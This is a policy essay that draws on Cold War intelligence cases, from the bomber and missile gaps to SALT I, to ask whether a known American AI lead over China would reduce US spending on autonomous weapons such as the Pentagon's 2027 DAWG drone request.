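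*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a simulation in which participants play governments and AI companies. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. This is weak evidence about real governments, because it comes from the recollections of three facilitators and the players faced none of the consequences of war. But if leaders took the possibility of such an attack seriously, a state that proved it was far ahead might have to use the money it saved on drones to protect its data centres.

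## Whether better intelligence lowered military budgets in the past

Edwin Land, who invented the Polaroid camera, was one of a group of scientists who urged American presidents to build spy planes and satellites. His argument was an early version of the idea that information can save money on arms. "We simply cannot afford to defend against all possible threats," he told Albert Wheelon, who later ran the CIA's science directorate. As Wheelon recalls in *And the Truth Shall Keep You Free*, Land thought a country had to know which threats it faced so that it could concentrate on those.

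Several times during the Cold War, the United States replaced an alarming guess about the Soviet Union with much better evidence. If governments spend less on guarding against unknown threats when uncertainty falls, American military spending should have fallen afterwards, or at least grown more slowly. But elections, wars and deficits were also changing budgets at the time, so none of these cases isolates the effect of better intelligence.

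### The bomber gap

In April 1955, American observers in Moscow saw as many as ten new jet bombers flying together in rehearsals for the May Day parade. *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council, stated that US intelligence had expected series production of this aircraft, later called the Bison, to begin only in the third quarter of that year. At an air display the same year, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten aircraft past the stand in different formations, so observers counted at least 20. Analysts then allowed for bombers out of service that day and assumed a total of up to 40.

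From this evidence, the American agencies forecast in March 1956 that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 of the slower Bear bombers by mid-1959. They admitted they could not estimate the future force "with a confidence that satisfies us". The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports that the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, so the forecast was more than three times the actual total.

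Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2 spy planes made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. Their photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers, according to a CIA account reproduced in the C&E Museum's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. But official estimates stayed too high until the end of 1957 and came close to reality only in 1958.

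President Dwight Eisenhower had wanted a smaller bomber programme than Congress did. In 1956, Congress voted about $900 million more for the Air Force than he had requested, and he was reluctant to spend it. His administration slowed production of the B-52, the main American heavy bomber, in 1957. Even so, the United States had built 744 B-52s when production ended in 1962. Total defence spending rose from $42.5 billion in fiscal 1956 to $49.0 billion in fiscal 1959, according to the federal government's historical budget tables.

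The U-2 photographs probably helped Eisenhower resist a larger military programme, but he might have done so without them. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, he thought the Soviet threats were inflated and cared more about limiting budget deficits. He also could not show the photographs to his critics, because the flights were secret. He first told Congress that the bomber gap was "always a fiction" in January 1961, days before he left office, in a message quoted by the history site Weapons and Warfare.

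### The missile gap

By then, Americans were more worried about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. A Soviet ICBM had put the Sputnik satellite into orbit in October 1957. In 1958, according to Weapons and Warfare, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961. A later *National Intelligence Estimate*, written before the United States had satellite photographs, described one possible Soviet programme that could severely damage most American bomber bases in a single salvo by about mid-1961.

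The missile gap became an issue in the presidential election of 1960. The American press was crediting the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers when the United States had none, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified recollection. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the CIA and the Air Force had produced conflicting reports. The Air Force's report showed Soviet superiority, and someone leaked it to Senator Stuart Symington. Symington passed it to John F. Kennedy, who believed it and used it in his campaign. McNamara said he needed about three weeks to find out that the report was wrong.

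The first successful photographic satellite, from the Corona programme, returned its film in August 1960 after a long series of failures. In one day it photographed more of the Soviet Union than the U-2s had in four years, according to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007). But the dispute over the number of Soviet launchers lasted another year. Estimates within the intelligence community ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum of 6 September 1961 published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

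Two weeks later, the agencies settled on 10 to 25. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) sets out their reasoning. Analysts had learned what the launch pads at the Soviet test range looked like and then searched for similar ones elsewhere. They positively identified three missile complexes under construction. At Yur'ya, the most advanced, they counted eight launchers arranged in pairs. They believed they had good coverage of a little over half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put missiles, and the upper figure of 25 allowed for some they had missed. A CIA essay credits human sources and intercepted communications as well as photographs.

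The head of Air Force intelligence saw the same evidence and disagreed. He believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies forecast 75 to 125. He believed this partly because he took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of military strength. A later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the number at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, so his forecast of 250 for mid-1963 was too high.

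The new estimate was much less reassuring about the following years than about 1961. The analysts thought the Soviet Union had so few ICBMs because its first model was too cumbersome to deploy widely. They believed the Soviets were waiting for a better model, and expected the number of launchers to grow at least fivefold in less than two years.

### Why the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles

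Eisenhower's last plans provided for about 540 Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM. McNamara settled on 1,000, although he knew by then that the missile gap favoured the United States. His *Mutual Deterrence* speech (September 1967) listed the resulting force as 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara said 400 of them would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

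McNamara later explained the number. Designing, buying and deploying a missile force took about seven years, so he had to estimate how many weapons the Soviet Union would have seven years ahead. Since nobody in Washington knew what Soviet leaders intended, his staff based the estimate on what the Soviet Union was capable of building. "Now, we were wrong," McNamara said in the interview published by the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union built less than it could have, and the United States ended up with more weapons than it needed to retaliate after an attack. Corona could photograph only missiles that already existed, so the United States still planned for the worst case when it estimated the Soviet Union's future force.

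McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, gave a more political explanation. As quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), he wrote that McNamara chose a number Congress would find "acceptably large" and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. The Air Force instead wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 missiles. Kennedy had also just won an election after accusing his opponents of letting the country fall behind.

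Promises to allies also made it harder to cut the missile force. In the summer of 1961, while the Soviet Union was pressuring West Berlin, Kennedy asked Congress for more money for the armed forces. In December 1963, less than a month after Kennedy's assassination, McNamara told NATO ministers about the state of American nuclear forces in a speech also meant to reassure them of President Lyndon Johnson's commitment, according to History in Pieces. A president who cut the missile force would have had to explain the cut to allies who relied on it, using photographs he could not show in public.

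Better intelligence may still have prevented a much larger build-up. By McNamara's account, the commander of the bomber and missile forces wanted 10,000 Minutemen, and the Air Force's chief of staff had cut the request to 3,000. McNamara might have found these requests harder to refuse if the CIA had still believed in hundreds of Soviet missiles. *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1995) reports a former senior CIA official's estimate that the whole Corona programme cost $850 million, so even a modest reduction in the build-up would have covered the cost of the satellites. But Bundy's account suggests that what Congress would tolerate mattered more than any count of Soviet launchers.

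Total defence spending fell from $54.8 billion in fiscal 1964 to $50.6 billion in fiscal 1965. By then the government had paid for much of its new missile force, and Johnson was holding down the budget to win support for a tax cut. The absence of a missile gap probably made the reduction easier. The Vietnam War then raised spending to almost $82 billion by fiscal 1968, an increase far larger than any saving.

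Johnson believed that the United States had armed against imaginary threats. In March 1967, he told an audience in Tennessee that satellite photographs had shown earlier guesses about Soviet missiles to be far off, and that the country had been building things it did not need. A National Reconnaissance Office document also quotes him as saying of the satellites, "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has." His Tennessee remarks are good evidence that part of the arms spending had been insurance against uncertainty, but they do little to show that information eliminates such spending, because he spoke about five and a half years after the new estimate, when the 1,000 Minutemen were nearly complete, and his government kept them.

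### Money moved to other weapons

Once the United States had decided how many missiles to build, it spent money on improving them. A planning document from the mid-1960s, since published by the National Security Archive, kept the basic numbers of missiles and bombers unchanged but called for major improvements to the missile force. The most important improvement, which arrived in 1970, allowed one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target.

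Missile defence followed a similar course. The US military chiefs wanted a system called Nike-X, and argued for it by pointing to Tallinn, a Soviet system that might be able to shoot down American warheads. At first, intelligence analysts could not tell whether Tallinn was meant to stop missiles, aircraft or both. The Office of the Historian reports that the chiefs used this ambiguity to support their case, and that later evidence showed Tallinn was weak and did not seriously threaten America's ability to retaliate.

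The chiefs did not get the full missile defence they wanted. The evidence about Tallinn had weakened one reason for building it and probably helped McNamara to resist it. But in the same September 1967 speech in which he described the American missile force, he announced that the government would build a smaller system, mainly to defend against a future Chinese attack. Republicans had been preparing to accuse Johnson of neglecting missile defence in the 1968 election.

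### The Soviet response to being behind

In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced publicly that the United States had far stronger nuclear forces than the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders already knew how few ICBMs they had, but now they learned that Washington knew it too, which made the American lead shared knowledge.

The Soviet Union spent more when it was behind in ICBMs, even though a follower that accepts it cannot win has a reason to spend less, as in the simplest model of a contest over a prize. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within reach of the United States. Many historians think one motive was to make up for its shortage of ICBMs. It then built ICBMs in large numbers.

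| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50–100 | Estimate before the September revision |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Revised estimate |
| Mid-1963 | 75–125 | Forecast made in September 1961 |
| Mid-1964 | 205–235 | Later estimate |
| Fiscal 1968 | 600–700 | McNamara's forecast |
| October 1972 | 1,527 | Later estimate |

The figure for 1972 comes from a declassified estimate, published by The Black Vault, that calls the previous decade's build-up "vigorous and costly". McNamara thought American superiority had stimulated it. The National Security Archive (2021) similarly concludes that neither superpower wanted to be in the weaker position. However, American analysts in 1961 believed that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, so part of the build-up would probably have happened anyway.

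Satellite intelligence had shown President Johnson's predecessor that he was buying too much, but as the Soviet force grew, it began to give Johnson reasons to buy more. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in fiscal 1968, compared with 514 to 582 in the latest intelligence forecast.

Secrecy also limited the effect of the good news. In 1961, a State Department official proposed showing Soviet officials a Corona photograph, and a CIA security officer objected that this would do "grievous damage to our collection efforts". Richelson reports that the US government did not officially admit having photographic satellites until 1978. Most legislators who voted on missile budgets, and all voters, therefore had to take the government's word for what the satellites had photographed. Soviet secrecy also hurt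 the Soviet Union. *The Need to Know*, a January 1963 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that many experts on the country thought American "overbuilding" against poorly defined threats worked to the Soviets' disadvantage.

### The CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending

Satellite images showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not what share of its economy it spent on arms. The CIA estimated that share by listing what Soviet forces bought and did, and multiplying each item by its likely price in roubles. Until 1976, it put military spending at about 6 to 8 percent of Soviet output. That year it raised the figure to 11 to 13 percent, mainly because new evidence showed that Soviet weapons cost about twice as much as it had assumed. Its count of tanks, ships and missiles hardly changed.

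Americans could draw opposite conclusions from the new figure. Spending an eighth of output on arms, rather than a fourteenth, suggested that the Soviet government was more determined than they had thought, and critics of the CIA emphasised this. But the government was also getting less for its money, because its arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had thought, and it would find a long arms race harder to afford.

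In the same year, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside critics, called Team B, examine the agency's secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. The panel included a group under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes that studied Soviet aims. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and that the CIA had consistently underestimated this aim. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines without listening for them, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one unnoticed. It also forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it turned out to have.

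Team B and the CIA's own analysts had access to the same evidence and disagreed mostly about Soviet intentions, so more photographs would not have settled the dispute. If a panel can treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment, it can justify spending against almost any threat.

The alarming news of 1976 did not raise American spending at once. Defence spending grew from $90 billion in fiscal 1976 to $116 billion in fiscal 1979, but almost all of the increase was inflation. The large increases came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the election of Ronald Reagan in 1980. NATO's members had also promised in the late 1970s to raise military spending by 3 percent a year after inflation. In fiscal 1985, the United States spent $253 billion, at least a third more than in fiscal 1980 after inflation.

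In 1983, the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, not the 4 to 5 percent it had previously estimated, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all. American military spending still rose from $210 billion in fiscal 1983 to $282 billion in fiscal 1987. Supporters of the build-up could argue that Soviet purchases had levelled off at a very high rate, so the Soviet arsenal was still growing. Congress began to restrain the defence budget in 1985, mainly because of the federal deficit.

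### The Washington Naval Treaty

Spending fell more clearly when governments combined information with limits on what each could build. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building large fleets of battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction, if the others made similar cuts. The 1922 treaty fixed the total tonnage of such ships at a ratio of 5 for the United States and Britain to 3 for Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also stopped most new construction for ten years.

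Secret intelligence helped to set the ratio. Japan at first demanded 7 tons for every 10 American tons. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and learned that its government would accept 6 if it had to, so Hughes held out for 6. This intelligence reduced the number of ships by revealing what Japan would agree to, which the Americans could not have learned by counting its fleet.

US Navy spending fell from about $650 million in fiscal 1921 to about $333 million in fiscal 1923. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 caused only part of this drop. The navy was still shrinking after the war, having spent about $2 billion in fiscal 1919, and Congress was tired of paying for battleships. But the treaty stopped work on ships already under construction and gave each government a reason to expect its rivals to stop too. Japan, whose armed forces were taking about half of the national budget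 in 1921, also reduced its naval spending.

The navies soon began to compete in building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The three main powers failed to agree on cruisers in 1927 and reached a deal only in 1930. The saving lasted about as long as the governments wanted the limits. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

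### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Talks on nuclear arms began with an argument about how offence and defence are connected. In the interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara gives the example of a state that needs 1,000 missiles to deter an attack. If its rival builds a missile defence, some of the 1,000 will no longer get through, so the state has to build more. At a summit in June 1967, he put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive describes as "bemused". Five years later, the two governments signed the main results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

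Satellites made both agreements possible because each side could check the other's launchers without sending inspectors. The interim agreement froze ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) allowed each side two defended sites, which a 1974 amendment reduced to one. The United States completed one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation. Defending the whole country would have cost tens of billions of dollars, so the treaty probably saved a great deal of money.

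There is less evidence that the agreement on offensive missiles saved money. It limited launchers but not warheads, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s as each missile carried more of them. Total American defence spending fell slightly, from $79 billion in fiscal 1972 to $77 billion in fiscal 1973, then rose to $87 billion by fiscal 1975, but the end of the Vietnam War and high inflation explain most of these changes. The savings from SALT I came from missile defences, which it nearly prohibited, since the money for the weapons it permitted went into improving them.

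### The cuts after 1989

The largest reductions came when the rivalry itself ended. American defence spending fell from $304 billion in fiscal 1989 to $266 billion in fiscal 1996, a drop of more than a quarter after inflation. The number of active-duty troops fell from 2.1 million to about 1.5 million.

Western governments learned a great deal about the Soviet Union in these years, some of it from the Soviet government. In May 1989, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the defence budget was 77 billion roubles, almost four times the previously published figure but still well below the CIA's estimate. He had also promised to cut the armed forces by 500,000 men, and Soviet troops began to leave Eastern Europe. The communist governments there fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Gorbachev could have published a false budget figure much more easily than he could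 have faked the loss of an alliance.

The deficit was also a factor, and Congress had been approving less for defence each year, after inflation, since the mid-1980s. New treaties cut nuclear missiles and conventional forces in Europe and let inspectors check the reductions on site. The effects of the deficit, the treaties and the Soviet collapse are hard to separate, but only the collapse could explain cuts on this scale for so long. It changed what Americans believed about the danger of war as well as about the number of Soviet weapons.

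### What the cases have in common

Better information about a rival's strength did not by itself produce a large, lasting cut in any of these cases. It seems to have helped most when leaders already wanted to spend less, as Eisenhower did on bombers and McNamara did when the Air Force requested 10,000 missiles. The largest savings came when a treaty restricted both sides or the rival stopped being an enemy.

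Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which was usually the stronger side. Historians can also study spending requests that officials refused more easily than requests that nobody made because an estimate was reassuring. The cases may therefore understate how much intelligence saved. Still, they are strong evidence against the idea that a government will cut its insurance spending as soon as it learns that the threat is smaller. In the 1960s, the American government had unusually good evidence of its lead, but it kept building up its forces for years.

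### Counting missiles and judging software

The missile gap was also easier to measure than the AI gap. Satellites could photograph an ICBM complex under construction, and analysts could count its launchers to work out how many missiles it could fire in the first salvo, which was eight at Yur'ya. In 1961, analysts estimated that a complex took about two years to build, or 18 months with experience, so they had time to find a new one before it was ready. Over the same 18 to 24 months, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site would grow roughly six- to elevenfold if it kept doubling every seven months. An estimate of a rival's AI could be badly out of date before a defence ministry had finished one annual budget.

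The number of weapons a state has is a poor measure of what its AI can do, because AI models can be copied. Once a state has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas adding a Minuteman meant building another missile and digging another silo. A software update could also improve thousands of drones that a rival had already counted, with no change visible from above.

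Rivals could also observe missile tests. From January to mid-September 1961, American intelligence followed 39 launches at the main Soviet test range and could often tell whether they had succeeded. In the mid-1960s, McNamara warned that the United States might see a Soviet programme for multiple warheads only about three years before the Soviet Union deployed them in significant numbers. Rivals would get much less notice of a new AI model, because a laboratory can test it inside a building and put it to use within weeks.

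AI is more like the Tallinn system than a missile silo, because its purpose is hard to tell from the outside. Americans could see that Tallinn existed long before they knew what it could do. Similarly, a single data centre could train a model for hacking, run a shopping assistant or do both. Counting chips would narrow estimates of a state's capabilities, as counting launchers did, but it would leave much more room for the kind of argument that Team B made.

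AI is easier to assess than missiles in one respect, because American engineers can test an open-weight Chinese model themselves, which they could never do with a Soviet ICBM. But testing existing models would not remove the difficulty faced by McNamara, who had to buy weapons for the rival he expected in seven years.

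## Whether a known AI lead would cut spending on autonomous weapons

In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in fiscal 2027. The office had received $225.9 million the year before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. If the United States is spending to guard against the possibility that China's AI is very good, this request should include some of that spending.

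### What the $54.6 billion would buy

The request is about 240 times the previous year's figure, but spending on unmanned weapons would not grow nearly that fast. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request puts "all unmanned efforts" under one office for the first time, including purchases, maintenance and training. The armed services used to pay for much of this themselves. Some of the money is also for weapons that are unmanned but not autonomous, such as remotely piloted drones, and some is for supplying troops under attack.

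The Pentagon's request for similar purposes a year earlier is a fairer comparison. That request was $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

| Measure | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG alone | $0.23 billion received | $54.6 billion | 242 |
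| Autonomous systems and drones | $13.4 billion requested | $53.6 billion | 4.0 |
| The same, plus counter-drone weapons | $16.5 billion requested | $74.6 billion | 4.5 |

The last row is only approximate, because the 2027 figure also includes some munitions and the unmanned jets that will accompany fighters.

Even a fourfold increase may overstate the growth, because DAWG would have up to five years to spend its money, though it could spend it in two if necessary. The $53.6 billion would average $10.7 billion a year over five years, which is less than the Pentagon sought for 2026, or $26.8 billion a year over two, which is twice the 2026 request. The services could also spread some of their 2026 money over more than one year, so the growth rate is uncertain.

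### The dispute in Congress

Only $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the Trump administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs a simple majority in the Senate rather than the 60 votes most bills need to move forward. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had put fast-changing technologies in this package partly to have more freedom over when to spend the money.

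Republicans controlled both chambers and did not need Democratic votes, but they disagreed among themselves. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reports that the House adopted a much smaller plan in July by two votes, with $60 billion for defence, and that the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections. Even the $60 billion would mainly replace munitions and meet other needs from the war with Iran, according to McDougal (2026), in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*. In the regular budget, the House Appropriations Committee's bill includes $1 billion for DAWG, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*.

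Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, after which Republicans will no longer be able to use reconciliation. On 18 November, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was still an open question whether he had the votes for a defence package (CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). The Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

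Senate appropriators tried to save part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* allots $40.6 billion to long-term munitions contracts and $9.4 billion to Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system. If both sums come out of the $69 billion, about $19 billion is left, and DAWG would get little more than a third of its request even if it received all of it.

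Congress had still not settled the budget on 3 December, eight days before government funding was due to run out. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes talks on a temporary spending bill that might also limit the war in Iran. The dispute over whether DAWG gets $1 billion or $54.6 billion has been about procedure, party votes and Iran, and very little about estimates of Chinese AI.

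### A permanent command

The Autonomous Warfare Command could keep demand for these weapons high even if the 2027 request fails. The idea also has support in Congress, where the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star command for robotic and autonomous systems in June, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), three months before Hegseth announced his. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Officials wrote in a memo obtained by Vincent that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no law for the command.

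The command also has a funding problem. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that its start-up money is to come from the reconciliation bill. But a headquarters changes the politics of later budgets. *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026), a law-firm blog post about an earlier plan for a lower-level command, told contractors that a permanent command would be a lasting source of "sustained demand". Hegseth is also creating career paths for officers who specialize in autonomous warfare, and they will have reasons to defend their budget that are unrelated to the latest tests of Chinese models.

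### What China spends

China publishes no budget for autonomous weapons, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate of one. Its total military spending is also disputed. China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion), while SIPRI estimated its military spending at $336 billion. The difference is larger than the Pentagon's entire fiscal 2027 request for drones and counter-drone weapons.

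American budgets give a very rough guide to what China might spend on autonomous systems. The Pentagon requested about 1.3 percent of the defence budget for them in fiscal 2026 and 3.7 percent in fiscal 2027. Similar shares of SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending would be between $4 billion and $12 billion a year. The true figure could lie well outside this range, since China may divide its budget differently.

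China can also buy more drones than the United States for the same money, because it makes most of the parts. The Chinese army's published tenders don't show the scale of its purchases, as most are for small experiments. American planners therefore have to allow for uncertainty about Chinese spending, prices and output as well as AI, and testing Chinese models reduces only the uncertainty about AI.

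### Why the Pentagon wants the money

The quality of Chinese AI is not prominent among the reasons officials have given for the request. At the April briefing, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the Pentagon's planning of forces and resources, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones "at cost and scale". He said that drones and counter-drone weapons now change within weeks, while American defence production usually takes years. Hegseth also cited Ukraine when he announced the new command, saying the lesson was the need for a system built to adapt, not that any one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

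The war with Iran provided further reasons to buy drones, which would apply even if China had no AI. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth millions. He added that drones can hold dangerous positions in place of soldiers.

The size of China's forces affects this spending more directly than an AI lead does. DAWG absorbed the Replicator programme, whose cheap drones were meant particularly for the Pacific. A planner who fears a large Chinese force has a reason to buy many drones, but Chinese factory output is a better guide to the size of that force than knowing which state leads in AI.

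Munitions shortages could either raise or lower spending on autonomous weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that operations in 2026 showed that American munitions stocks were low and industrial capacity was limited. Cheap drones could replace some missiles, but the two also compete for money, and the Senate's bill funded missiles well.

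Industrial policy partly explains the timing. DAWG plans to spend heavily on purchases and training in the first years, then reduce spending to a level that keeps factories running without producing too many drones.

Chinese AI probably matters most for weapons that choose their own targets, which the United States may develop if its competitors do. The officials' public explanations could also understate their concern, since some of it may be classified.

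### How much of the money depends on China's AI

A dollar in the DAWG request is insurance against Chinese AI only if it pays for something whose value depends on the quality of AI models, and only if the Pentagon is spending it because China's AI might be better than expected.

Cheap attack drones, spare parts, supply vehicles and training for drone pilots mostly fail the first test. Large unmanned aircraft, software for coordinating swarms and defences against intelligent swarms may pass it. These last three could plausibly account for a quarter to a half of the money.

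The insurance is probably between a tenth and a third of that portion. The low figure is based on how rarely officials mention Chinese AI, and the high figure is the average saving in the contest model when both governments stop assuming the worst.

Multiplying the two shares gives 2.5 to 17 percent of the request, or about $1.4 billion to $9 billion. The most likely figure seems to be 5 to 10 percent, or roughly $3 billion to $5 billion. The two shares are judgements, and a detailed breakdown of DAWG's plans could change them considerably. But for Chinese AI to account for half of the request, the true figure would have to be five times the top of that likely range.

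The estimate covers spending that better information could change in either direction, so it isn't an estimate of savings. If the US government learned that Chinese AI was better than it had thought, it would probably spend more on these items.

### A record request despite an American lead

US agencies reported an American lead in AI throughout this period. CAISI tested Chinese models and found them behind in September 2025, in May 2026 (by eight months) and again in July. Hegseth announced the new command two months after the July results, and in November Trump was still urging the Senate to pass the $350 billion package.

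This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which credible news of a lead is enough to lower spending. It is weaker evidence that information can never help. CAISI does not write the Pentagon's budget. Its tests cannot rule out stronger Chinese models that nobody has released, and a lead of eight months may not reassure a general. The request might have been even larger if CAISI had found China ahead.

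The Pentagon submitted its request when published tests favoured the United States, and mainly justified it by citing wars in which neither side depended on frontier models. Better tests could have made the published results more precise, but no more relevant to that justification.

### If the leader is sure of its lead

Suppose Washington became certain that American AI, released and unreleased, was eight months ahead of China's. The argument for cutting spending is that the United States would have time to respond to surprises. The Pentagon could buy prototypes of advanced swarms instead of full production runs, and order the rest only if China began to catch up. On the estimate above, this might save a few billion dollars.

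The same certainty could make autonomous weapons better value for money. Suppose an army has to destroy 5,000 targets. Only drones can reach 1,000 of them, and either drones or missiles can reach the rest. A drone costs $50,000, but the army assumes that the enemy's AI-guided defences will stop four in five, so destroying a target with drones costs $250,000. Destroying one with missiles costs $150,000. The army therefore uses drones only for the 1,000 targets that missiles cannot reach, and spends $850 million in total, including $250 million on drones.

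Then the army learns that the enemy's AI is poor and its defences will stop only one drone in five. Hitting a target with drones now costs $62,500, so the army uses drones for all 5,000 targets. Its total spending falls by 63 percent, to $312.5 million, but its spending on autonomous weapons, in this case the drones, rises by a quarter.

Total military spending might not fall either. The Senate Appropriations Committee added about $92 billion to the items it cared about most, but offset almost all of it with cuts elsewhere in the same budget, so its bill came within about $25 million of the president's request for the regular budget. Legislators who treat the total as more or less fixed would spend any savings from drones on something else.

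Money saved on autonomous weapons could go to many other military programs. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) notes that the Pentagon proposed reducing or ending funding for the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. Two House committees responded by adding 27 and 47 percent to the Army's aircraft purchases, according to McDougal. The leading state could also spend the money on AI. The Pentagon's 2027 request already includes $58.5 billion for AI and a system to link the services' command networks, DefenseScoop reports.

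### Extending the lead or using it as room for restraint

People who agree that the United States is ahead still disagree about what it should do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for making the lead larger. According to the paper, the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, closed off access to chips in foreign data centres and prevented distillation. It predicts that without these measures, Chinese companies will stay close behind or overtake them.

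Anthropic argues that an authoritarian government with the best AI could watch and repress its people on a scale that human police could not manage. It believes such a government could also gain a military advantage, because a new capability in targeting or swarm coordination can reach the field in "weeks, not years". It also argues that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without enough testing. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression and gives the United States more influence in negotiations with China.

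The paper does not propose higher spending on autonomous weapons, and most of its proposals would cost the Pentagon little. A large AI lead could even justify cuts if it deterred China by itself. But the same policies would show China that the United States meant to keep it behind, which would give the Chinese army a reason to seek security by other means. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, since they would restrict its Chinese competitors.

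Those who favour restraint also base their argument on the leader's margin of time, as opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb did. They argue that a leader in AI has time to delay the most dangerous weapons, offer limits and see whether the follower accepts them. If the follower refuses, the leader has lost some time but is still ahead.

Both camps see a role for talks with China, but they disagree about whether to build the American lead or make an offer first. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large, so it would build the lead before negotiating. However, no size of lead is obviously enough. Advocates of restraint would offer something while the lead exists, though a lead of eight months might disappear before the talks produce anything.

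How much an agreement would cut spending on autonomous weapons depends largely on whether its limits cover those weapons. An agreement to slow the development of frontier models could leave both armies free to buy as many cheap drones as before.

### If the follower knows it is behind

Chinese companies already know a lot about their position. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that a chip shortage could leave them further behind. After Mythos Preview appeared, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its rival had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

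A government that believes a rival leads in AI could save money by giving up contests it expects to lose. It might cancel a drone swarm that relies on its best models if it expected American software to defeat the swarm. The contest model supports this choice when the AI gap is very large.

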